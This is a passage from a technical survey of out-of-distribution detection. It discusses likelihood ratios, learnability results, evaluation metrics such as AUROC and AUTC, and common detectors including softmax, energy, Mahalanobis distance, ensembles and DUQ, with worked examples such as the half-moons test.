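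Li and colleagues then replace the true ID density with that of a deliberately wrong model, N(μ,1), and move its mean μ to the left. At μ = −1, the AUROC has already risen from 0.855 to 0.919. As μ goes to minus infinity, the model becomes useless as a description of the ID data, but the AUROC approaches the maximum of 0.921. This is because the model's density now falls as x increases, so ranking by density becomes the same as ranking by x. A better model of the ID data can therefore make a worse detector. This doesn't give us a recipe for building detectors, since we have to know that the OOD inputs lie to the right. Moving μ to plus infinity would lower the AUROC to 0.079.

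Another weakness of density is that changing coordinates can change how it ranks inputs. Li and colleagues note that such a change does not affect the likelihood ratio. If we record the same inputs as e^x instead of x, the true ID density ranks them exactly as the wrong model with μ = −1 did, and the AUROC becomes 0.919.

### What a score assumes about the alternative

The table compares three ways of flagging inputs when the ID distribution is N(0,1). The OOD distribution in the last column, which has mean 0 and variance 0.01, comes from *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of OOD inputs caught when 5% of ID inputs are wrongly flagged.

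| Flag inputs with | OOD = N(2,1) | OOD = N(−2,1) | OOD = N(0,0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large x | 0.921; 64% | 0.079; 0.01% | 0.500; 0% |
| Low ID density | 0.855; 52% | 0.855; 52% | 0.063; 0% |
| High ID density | 0.145; 0.7% | 0.145; 0.7% | 0.937; 47% |

Each of these tests is a likelihood-ratio test against some alternative. Flagging large x is best against N(2,1), and flagging high density is best against the bunched distribution. Flagging low density is best if OOD inputs are equally likely to come from N(2,1) and N(−2,1). A designer who picks any of these scores therefore makes an assumption, stated or not, about the OOD inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* argues on similar grounds that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not just a fix for density scores that fail.

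Zhang and colleagues prove that no score works against every OOD distribution if the detector judges one input at a time, even if it knows the ID distribution exactly. Their proof uses the fact that a score reduces each input to a single number, so different inputs can share a score. One can then build an OOD distribution that changes how often those inputs occur without changing how often each score occurs.

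For the density score, we can do this by taking ID inputs and removing their minus signs. The density is the same at −x and x, so the scores have the same distribution and the AUROC is 0.5. Flagging large x would do better here, catching 10% of OOD inputs at 5% false alarms, but this score also fails to detect some OOD distributions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any formal analysis of a detector has to specify which OOD distributions the detector is meant to detect.

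### When OOD inputs are rare

Knowing the alternative is still not enough to tell us whether a flagged input is really OOD. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\times\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

The last factor is the base rate, which describes how common OOD inputs are before we look at x.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and uses the best test from the example above. It catches 64 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495, so only 64 of its 559 alarms (about 11%) are correct. If half of the inputs were OOD, the same test at the same threshold would raise 3,450 alarms, of which 3,200 (93%) would be correct.

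The AUROC is 0.921 in both cases because it compares one random ID input with one random OOD input, however common each kind is. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) state formally in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that AUROC depends on the ID and OOD distributions but not on the proportions in which they are mixed. AUPR, with OOD as the positive class, falls from about 0.92 for the balanced mixture to 0.27 when 1% of inputs are OOD.

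A stricter threshold would make the alarms more reliable, but it would miss more OOD inputs. Raising the cut-off from 1.645 to 3.09 cuts false alarms to about 10, but the system then catches only 14 OOD inputs. An input's score has to exceed 3.3 before the input is more likely to be OOD than ID, whereas it would only have to exceed 1 if there were equal numbers of each. The 495 false alarms at the lower cut-off might be acceptable if a person can dismiss each one at a glance, but not if each one stops a car.

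### When can a detector learn from ID data alone?

So far, we have assumed that the detector is given the exact ID distribution, but a real one must learn it from examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when detection can be learned this way. They consider a collection of situations, each with its own ID and OOD distributions, and an algorithm that must choose a model from a given class using only labelled ID examples. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as we like to the best performance of any model in the class, in every situation in the collection.

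One of their impossibility results is that detection is not learnable if the ID and OOD distributions overlap in at least one situation, the share of OOD inputs could be anything, and the model class includes a model that makes no errors on ID inputs and a model, possibly a different one, that makes none on OOD inputs. If the task is only to tell ID from OOD, a model that accepts everything and another that rejects everything satisfy the last condition. The Gaussian example suggests why detection is not learnable in such cases. The cut-off with the fewest errors is 1 if half of the inputs are OOD and 3.3 if 1% are, but the training examples look the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the cut-offs.

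The later version of the work proves similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on the share of OOD inputs. The difficulty here is that the best ranking depends on the OOD distribution. In the table above, the best ranking against N(2,1) is the exact reverse of the best ranking against N(−2,1), and the ID examples do not show which ranking is needed.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be unlearnable without overlap, if the collection includes every pair of distributions that do not overlap and the model class meets three conditions. For every input, the class must contain a model that flags it. There must be no limit on how many different inputs a model in the class can accept. The class must also have a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many points its models can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification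 learnable, and neural networks with standard activation functions generally have one.

Their positive results need further restrictions. Detection is learnable with a large enough network if the number of possible inputs is finite and there is no overlap. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10^1888 possible images in the Fashion-MNIST format, so the guarantee is of little use for predicting what a detector can learn from 60,000 of them.

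Assuming a gap between ID and OOD inputs is more useful. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. Their algorithm accepts an input only if it is within τ of some training example, so it never accepts an OOD input. It wrongly rejects ID inputs less often as the training examples fill the ID region. If the width of that region also has a known limit, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution in the collection. Without such a limit, detection is still learnable, but the number of examples needed depends on the distribution.

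Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthen the negative result. If we know that the distributions do not overlap but not how far apart they are, no algorithm can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of OOD inputs. When half the inputs are OOD, this bound is 25%, while never flagging anything gives an error of 50%.

These theorems are about guarantees across a whole collection, so an impossibility result does not mean that detectors fail on any particular pair. The positive results are also limited, because τ is an assumption about the OOD inputs. The assumption is plausible for shoes and digits but much less so for a hastily written 9 and a 4, and Fang and colleagues note that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

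### Arguments about the metrics

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a system in use has only one, so detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently in practice. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three detectors with different score distributions but the same AUROC, 84.68%. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detectors missed 46%, 80% and 54% of OOD inputs.

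They also object that researchers often choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset. They tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP, on other image datasets, keeping each detector's threshold fixed at a 5% false-alarm rate. ODIN missed 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, but 50.9% of the house numbers in SVHN. SNGP missed 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 4.95% of the SVHN images. Choosing ODIN's threshold to balance the two kinds of error on SVHN lowered its miss rate there to 18.5%, but raised its false-alarm rate to the same level. In practice, nobody could choose that threshold without already having the SVHN images.

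A further complaint is that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. If every ID input scores above every OOD input, the AUROC is 1 whether the gap is wide or tiny, although a tiny gap makes it easy to misplace the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose another metric, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), to measure this. It applies to scores between 0 and 1 where higher means more OOD-like. They plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves. This simplifies to

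$$\text{AUTC}=\tfrac12\big(1-(\bar s_{\text{OOD}}-\bar s_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

where the bars denote average scores. Lower values are better.

The formula also makes AUTC sensitive to rescaling of the scores, a weakness that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Squeezing scores below 0.5 towards 0 and scores above 0.5 towards 1 can improve a detector's AUTC without changing how it ranks any pair of inputs, so its AUROC stays the same. This makes AUTC hard to use for comparing detectors whose scores have different natural scales, although plotting the errors against the threshold still helps in choosing a threshold.

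AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) argues keeps the choice of one decision boundary from biasing an evaluation. This concern is reasonable when researchers compare methods for many possible uses, since a hospital and a photo app may tolerate very different rates of false alarms. AUROC's independence from the base rate is useful for the same reason. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, keeps AUROC as its main threshold-free metric and treats AUPR as secondary, noting that AUPR is sensitive to how common the positive class is.

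*What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and considers AUPR better suited to that case. AUPR helps only if the share of OOD inputs in the test set is roughly the same as in real use, which researchers seldom know. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) deals with this by reporting AUPR separately for each share it tests. Publishing the whole ROC curve would be more flexible still, because users could find the two error rates at a threshold they find acceptable and calculate precision from their own base rate. The curve would still cover only the OOD inputs in the test.

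## What do common detectors measure?

Most published detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they compute a score from a classifier already trained to tell known classes apart. They are easy to add to a system because they need no retraining, but they can use only what the classifier learned for its original task.

### Softmax and energy

In symbols, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)$$

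Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured how far the whole softmax distribution is from uniform, but the results correlated highly with those from the maximum probability alone. Other common variants use the distribution's entropy, which is highest when the classes are equally probable, or the largest logit before the softmax.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. With f_k(x) for the logit of class k, and leaving out an optional temperature setting, it is

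$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energy itself is the negative of this number, so an input with low energy gets a high score and counts as more ID-like. The largest logit usually dominates the sum. Here are both scores for three sets of ten logits:

| Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| One 5 and nine 0s | 94% | 5.06 |
| One 10 and nine 5s | 94% | 10.06 |
| Ten 8s | 10% | 10.30 |

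Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 and leaves the softmax unchanged. When all ten logits are 8, the softmax gives every class a probability of 0.1, so the MSP is at its minimum, yet the energy score is the highest in the table. The same input can therefore be the first rejected under MSP and the last rejected under the energy score.

Liu and colleagues link them with the equation

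$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k f_k(x)-s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

The log of the softmax confidence is the largest logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction removes much of what separates them from OOD inputs. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a house number from SVHN 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

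Across six OOD datasets, switching from MSP to the energy score cut this network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, SVHN and a set of texture photographs. The improvement was mostly near the threshold that FPR95 uses.

Liu and colleagues also describe energy as "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, but ordinary classifier training does not guarantee this alignment. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same function of x to every logit would not change the loss or the predictions. But it would change the energy score by that function. Training raises the correct class's logit on each example, but it lowers the other logits by the same total amount. Whether energy follows density therefore depends on how a particular network generalises.

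### Distance in feature space

Feature scores skip the final layer and compare an input's features with those of the training examples. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data normally vary. Write h(x) for the features of x, μ_c for the average features of class c in training, and Σ for the covariance matrix that describes how training features vary around their class averages. The score is

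$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the nearest class average along the first feature is one standard deviation away, so its squared distance is 1. An input 2 units away along the second feature is four standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 16. The score gives the most weight to features that vary least in the training data.

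The original method computed this distance at several layers, shifted each input slightly towards its closest class, and combined the layers' scores. Many later comparisons use only the last layer of features. A related score, KNN, measures the distance to the nearest training examples instead of to the class averages.

### Disagreement between networks

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains M networks on the same task from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Write p_m for the prediction of network m and p̄ for the average. The disagreement is

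$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(y\mid x)\,\|\,\bar p(y\mid x)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if all the networks make the same prediction.

Suppose two networks classify images as cats or trucks. For a blurred image, both give 50% to each class. For a strange image, one network gives 99% to "cat" and the other gives 99% to "truck". The average prediction is 50% for each class for both images, but the two networks' predictions differ only for the strange image.

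Researchers call the uncertainty about the blurred image aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data and would remain even if we knew the right model. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, given limited data. With H for entropy, the total splits exactly into the two:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\|\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

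The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both images. For the blurred image all of it is aleatoric, while for the strange image 0.08 bits are aleatoric and 0.92 epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty looks like the better signal for OOD detection because it should be high where the training data do little to determine the answer. In one test, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* used dogs as the known classes and other things as the unknown ones, and uncertainty estimates on the unknown images improved as the ensemble grew.

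### The objection of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input came from another distribution, which is what OOD detection requires. Logit scores measure how unsure a network is about which known label applies, and feature scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features. These scores can miss an OOD input that has familiar features and gets a confident label, and they can flag an ID input that is ambiguous or unusual. Li and colleagues call the use of classifiers trained only on ID data to detect OOD inputs "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

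Part of this objection applies to any detector built from ID data alone. As the Gaussian example showed, the best score depends on the OOD distribution, which the designer has to guess. But Li and colleagues' example points to a problem specific to classifiers. Their car-and-truck classifier never learned what separates dogs from vehicles, so no score computed from its features can recover that distinction, even if the designer knows exactly which OOD inputs will arrive.

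### When the features overlap

Li and colleagues demonstrated such a loss in a small experiment. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified them with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. For its task, the network needed to distinguish cats only from airplanes and trucks.

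To measure the problem in larger networks, they took two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs, a newer design), all trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then tested it on features it had not seen. They call this classifier an oracle because, unlike a real detector, it learns from examples of the OOD data it will face. The OOD datasets were photographs of textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and the dataset introduced in *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024). This last dataset contains images from a larger version of ImageNet, in classes that do not overlap with the usual 1,000.

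Even the oracle could not clearly separate ID from OOD on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error, which no detector using those features could remove. The gap is only an estimate of that error, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some inputs that a linear one cannot. Earlier layers of the network might also keep information that the last layer has lost.

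Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, so they failed to use some of the useful information available. Li and colleagues tested this by finding the main directions in which the combined ID and OOD features vary, and keeping only as many as gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. A real detector could not choose this number without OOD examples, and the best choice differed between datasets. With one of the transformers, keeping the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on textures and iNaturalist.

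The Mahalanobis score can improve when its model of the training features gets worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats every direction alike. The model fitted the ID features less well at each step, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD kept rising, possibly because the measured covariance gives little weight to directions in which ID features vary a lot, and new classes may differ from known ones in those directions.

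*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in documents and text. It examined a detector that switches off parts of a network and records how the network's internal representation of the input changes. Each test removed one class from training and used it as the OOD data. In 19 such tests, a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors fitted only to ID data did worse, by widely varying amounts. For office memos, the linear classifier reached 0.985 and the Mahalanobis score 0.937. For a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the linear classifier reached 0.882, while every ID-only detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

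Balachandran mistakenly labelled memos as OOD in his test, although the network had trained on them, and his detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. When he retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The first result was low because the test label was wrong; the detector had correctly scored the memos as similar to the training data.

### When confidence misleads

Logit scores also have the problem of overlapping features, because the network computes its logits from those features. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs had nearly the same distribution as its confidence on trucks.

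Confidence can also be misleadingly low on ID images for which several labels are reasonable. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label. A photograph of a desk, for example, may split a classifier's confidence between "keyboard" and "monitor" even though it contains nothing unfamiliar. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs and compared them with images from ImageNet-OOD. Logit scores distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, although the photographs come from the same distribution as the training data.

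They used FPR95 to measure how often 14 image models accept OOD inputs as ID on the three OOD datasets. The average was 66.5% for the MSP, and above 60% for the largest logit, the entropy and the energy score. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP of a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the OOD images. The largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of web images, still accepted 56%. On the "striped" class of the texture dataset, the logit scores performed close to chance.

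Li and colleagues found similar problems in text. They used a BART language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on new ID examples. With SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from image captions, as the OOD data, FPR95 was between 95% and 96% for all four logit scores. A detector that ignored its input would get 95%. With QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia text, FPR95 was 83% to 88% in their table but above 92% in their main text.

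The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and the model may therefore have a correct answer for each pair. Under Yang and colleagues' main definition, a detector should accept these inputs. The result does show that we cannot tell from the model's confidence where the sentences came from.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the MSP measures label uncertainty. It compares 21 existing detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet in different ways, and measures how well each detector separates three groups: ID images that the network classified correctly, ID images that it misclassified, and OOD images. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the detectors. GRAM compares statistics of the features at several layers with their values in training.

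| Score | Correct ID vs misclassified ID | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The MSP does not separate misclassified ID images from OOD images well, because both tend to get low confidence. GRAM is no better than chance at detecting misclassified ID images, but it separates correctly classified and misclassified ID images from OOD images equally well. Li and colleagues' description therefore fits the MSP well, but some feature-based scores are almost unaffected by whether the network classifies an image correctly.

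Combining logits and features does not reliably overcome the weaknesses of either. Li and colleagues added a normalised MSP to a normalised Mahalanobis score, which helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate method that also combines logits and features, did not consistently beat the separate scores either. Combining them does not help when the features of a dog and a cat overlap, because both parts of the combination are then wrong in the same way.

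### Why more data can make detection worse

Ensembles and Bayesian methods, which maintain a probability distribution over possible models, are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, while OOD inputs remain just as possible. Similarly, when we estimate how often a bent coin lands heads, the standard error falls from about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses to about half a point after 10,000, but the extra tosses don't make it any less likely that the next object we toss will be a die.

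A classifier's weights correspond to the coin's bias. With enough ID data, only one setting of the weights may remain plausible. All plausible models then make the same prediction for every input, including a dog that they all classify as a truck, so the epistemic term in the entropy formula falls to zero.

Li and colleagues tested this on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They fitted a final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Gaussian distribution to represent uncertainty about its weights. As they added training images, this distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until the method performed much like a single network with fixed weights.

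This argument works best when ID data determine the whole model, as they can for a linear layer on fixed features. A more flexible model can stay uncertain in regions without data. For example, a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, can be set up so that adding examples never reduces its uncertainty far from them. But whether this helps depends on the similarity measure. If the measure treats dogs and cats as alike, training on many cat images will make the model confident about dogs too.

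### What pretraining and outside examples add

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues is that many current models learn about far more than the classes a user wants to recognise. CLIP, for example, was trained on far more than vehicles, so a car-and-truck classifier built on it can keep features that distinguish dogs from both. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that scores on the older benchmarks are now so close to the maximum that recent methods are hard to compare.

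Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps. They compared 54 models and found that the MSP usually detected OOD images better in models with higher ImageNet accuracy, though results varied more among models above about 75% accuracy. Models pretrained on the larger ImageNet did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy, but their pretraining data included the classes that make up ImageNet-OOD. The result is therefore poor evidence about truly unfamiliar objects. It is still useful to someone who wants to reject any object outside a chosen list, which is how Miyai and colleagues define the task for models such as CLIP.

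Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on 12 models of increasing size and found that error fell with scale but did not disappear. For the largest DINOv2 model, the linear oracle still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD (an AUROC below 0.95). The best of six ordinary detection methods performed worse than the oracle on every model. Using OOD examples to choose the most useful features closed much of this gap, so even with better features, the ordinary methods still needed a way to identify the useful ones.

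Another reply is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on outside examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A broader set of outside examples would presumably do better, but designers of self-driving cars, for example, cannot collect examples of every strange thing that might appear on a road.

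Liu and colleagues had much more success with a broader set. They took a very large collection of small images from the web, removed any that also appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network to give the rest low energy scores. Average FPR95 on the six OOD datasets fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. With outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about outside images, the average was 8.5%. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes but not on MNIST, which looks very different from the photographs they used as outliers. Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy on known classes whose appearance had changed.

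### Useful scores that answer another question

A score can be misspecified and still useful, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's results with the MSP showed. Even Li and colleagues describe the MSP as "highly competitive" with more complicated methods. Their argument rules out a general guarantee, but it does not establish how often the MSP will fail on the inputs a particular system receives.

Label uncertainty may also be what a user needs if the aim is to catch wrong answers, as Guérin and colleagues propose. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores and found that simple ones based on softmax probabilities were the best at finding misclassified ID images, both for convolutional networks, which include ResNets, and for vision transformers.

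### How the network changes the ranking

No score was consistently best at detecting OOD images. With VGG-13, a convolutional network, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that energy and the largest logit did best on near-OOD data, while scores that use the geometry of the features did better on far-OOD data. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores more often measured how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

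Training affects a detector's AUROC even when the network's architecture stays the same. Krumpl and colleagues found that the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC across their 56 ResNet-50s. The pairing of a particular network with a particular detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did on its own. When they left out near-OOD data, on which all the detectors performed poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

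They also found that OOD detection does not always improve with classifier accuracy. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the ImageNet accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy further also squeeze the features together, which makes ID and OOD inputs overlap more. One example is MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. SCALE, which amplifies features before computing the energy score, had the best average rank, but its results varied a lot between networks. It was at or near its best on the standard ResNet-50, the kind of network researchers usually use to develop such methods.

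In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) explain one way these methods fail. SCALE multiplies every feature by e^r, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. In a ResNet the features cannot be negative, so r is at least 1. If the features are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the top half count as large, r is 8/6, or about 1.33. Many newer networks allow negative features. With 4, 2, −3 and −2, r falls to 1/6, and other values could make it negative, so r no longer means what the method's designers intended.

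The effect on benchmark results is severe. ASH-S, which applies the same multiplication but sets the smaller features to zero, had an AUROC of 0.897 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With ConvNeXt-B, a more accurate network whose features can be negative, its AUROC was 0.269, far below chance. The AUROC of plain energy, which does not use this ratio, also fell, from 0.840 to 0.594. Guglielmo and Masana's own method, which replaces an input's features with typical ID values in the same rank order before computing a score, was more stable, at 0.866 and 0.849.

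Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would suit a network without using any OOD data. They measured how tightly the training features of each class cluster and how these clusters are arranged, then used the measurements to shortlist detectors. Predictions learned from VGG-13 networks worked well on ResNet-18s. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by always using the strongest single detector. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size.

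## What can the half-moons test show?

In the half-moons test, researchers train a classifier on points in a plane and then map its confidence. They often use the test because the results are easy to visualise, according to *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025).

### The map

The points usually come from a function in scikit-learn, a Python library. One class lies along the upper half of a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and the other along the lower half of a circle of the same size centred on (1, 0.5), so one end of each crescent sits inside the other. The function adds noise by moving every point a small random amount. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) used 1,000 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The crescents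 are at least 0.5 apart, or five standard deviations, so the classes barely overlap and a small network can separate them.

After training, the researcher computes the network's confidence at every point of a fine grid and colours the plane to show it. Ideally, confidence is high near the crescents and low everywhere else, including the gap between them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues got this result with their own method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). An ensemble of ordinary networks had high uncertainty only in a band along the boundary between the classes.

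Each network in the ensemble grows more confident far from the data, as Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. All the networks also learned nearly the same boundary, a diagonal separating the top left of the plane from the bottom right, so they all confidently predict the same class at a point far out on the top left. The boundaries were this similar even though van Amersfoort and colleagues had dropped a standard constraint on the weights to make the networks more diverse.

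### How DUQ works

DUQ is a modern version of the radial basis function network. Each class c has a centroid e_c, a point that represents the class in feature space. For an input x, the network computes features f(x), and a learned matrix W_c converts them into the coordinates used for class c. A kernel then turns the distance from the centroid into a number between 0 and 1:

$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac1n\|W_c f(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

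Here n is the number of coordinates in a centroid, and σ is the length scale, which sets how quickly confidence falls with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its confidence. Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values don't have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero, indicating that no known class fits.

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It pulls an example's features towards the centroid of the correct class and pushes them away from the other centroids. Each centroid is a running average of its class's features and moves only slightly at each step. Older networks of this type were hard to train partly because their centroids were unstable.

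This training controls where the training examples end up in feature space, but not where other inputs do. The network may give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. Li and colleagues' network did this when it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, a 2024 paper on a related method, shows that it also happens on half-moons, where an ordinary network maps both crescents and a set of OOD points onto a single line in feature space. DUQ gives a confidence of 1 to any OOD point whose features land on a centroid, however far the point is from the data in the plane.

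To prevent this, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2-1\right)^2$$

The length of the gradient measures how fast the sum of the kernel values changes as the input moves, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The two-sided penalty discourages both too much and too little sensitivity to changes in the input. A one-sided penalty would apply only when the gradient is longer than 1, so it would not penalize a network that gave the same output for every input.

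In the maps, areas of high confidence extended from the crescents into empty parts of the plane when there was no penalty or only the one-sided version. The two-sided penalty removed these areas.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that they cannot fully explain why the gradient penalty works. At each input, the penalty has no effect on the network's sensitivity in directions at right angles to the gradient. This leaves one of two directions unconstrained in the half-moons data, but 783 of 784 for a Fashion-MNIST image. The half-moons map is therefore weak evidence that the penalty prevents collapse among images.

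### Do results on images match the map?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUQ on two dataset pairs. The table gives their AUROCs next to their half-moons results.

| Method | Half-moons map | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Confident only near the data | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| DUQ without the penalty | Also confident in some empty areas | 0.948 | 0.861 |
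| Five-network ensemble | Unsure only along the boundary | 0.861 | 0.933 |

DUQ beats the ensemble on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, as the half-moons map would suggest, though that pair has weaknesses of its own. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the five-network ensemble scores slightly higher than DUQ, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. An ensemble of ten networks reached 0.941. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that more complex data allow the members of an ensemble to differ while still fitting the training examples. If so, the ensemble did badly on half-moons because the task is so simple, and its map is weak evidence of how it handles photographs.

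The map also doesn't reliably show how much the penalty helps. The penalty looks essential on the map, and it did raise the AUROC considerably on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the best setting, λ = 0.05, added only 0.007, and setting λ to 1, as in the half-moons experiment, lowered the AUROC to 0.934. Even without the penalty, DUQ easily beat the ensemble on this pair, although van Amersfoort and colleagues call its map without the penalty "significantly worse".

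Some designs that produced good maps failed on larger problems. Van Amersfoort and colleagues got strong results on half-moons with an invertible network, which cannot give two different inputs the same features, but they could not make such networks accurate on images. Applying the penalty directly to the features also worked on half-moons but gave unsatisfactory results on larger datasets.

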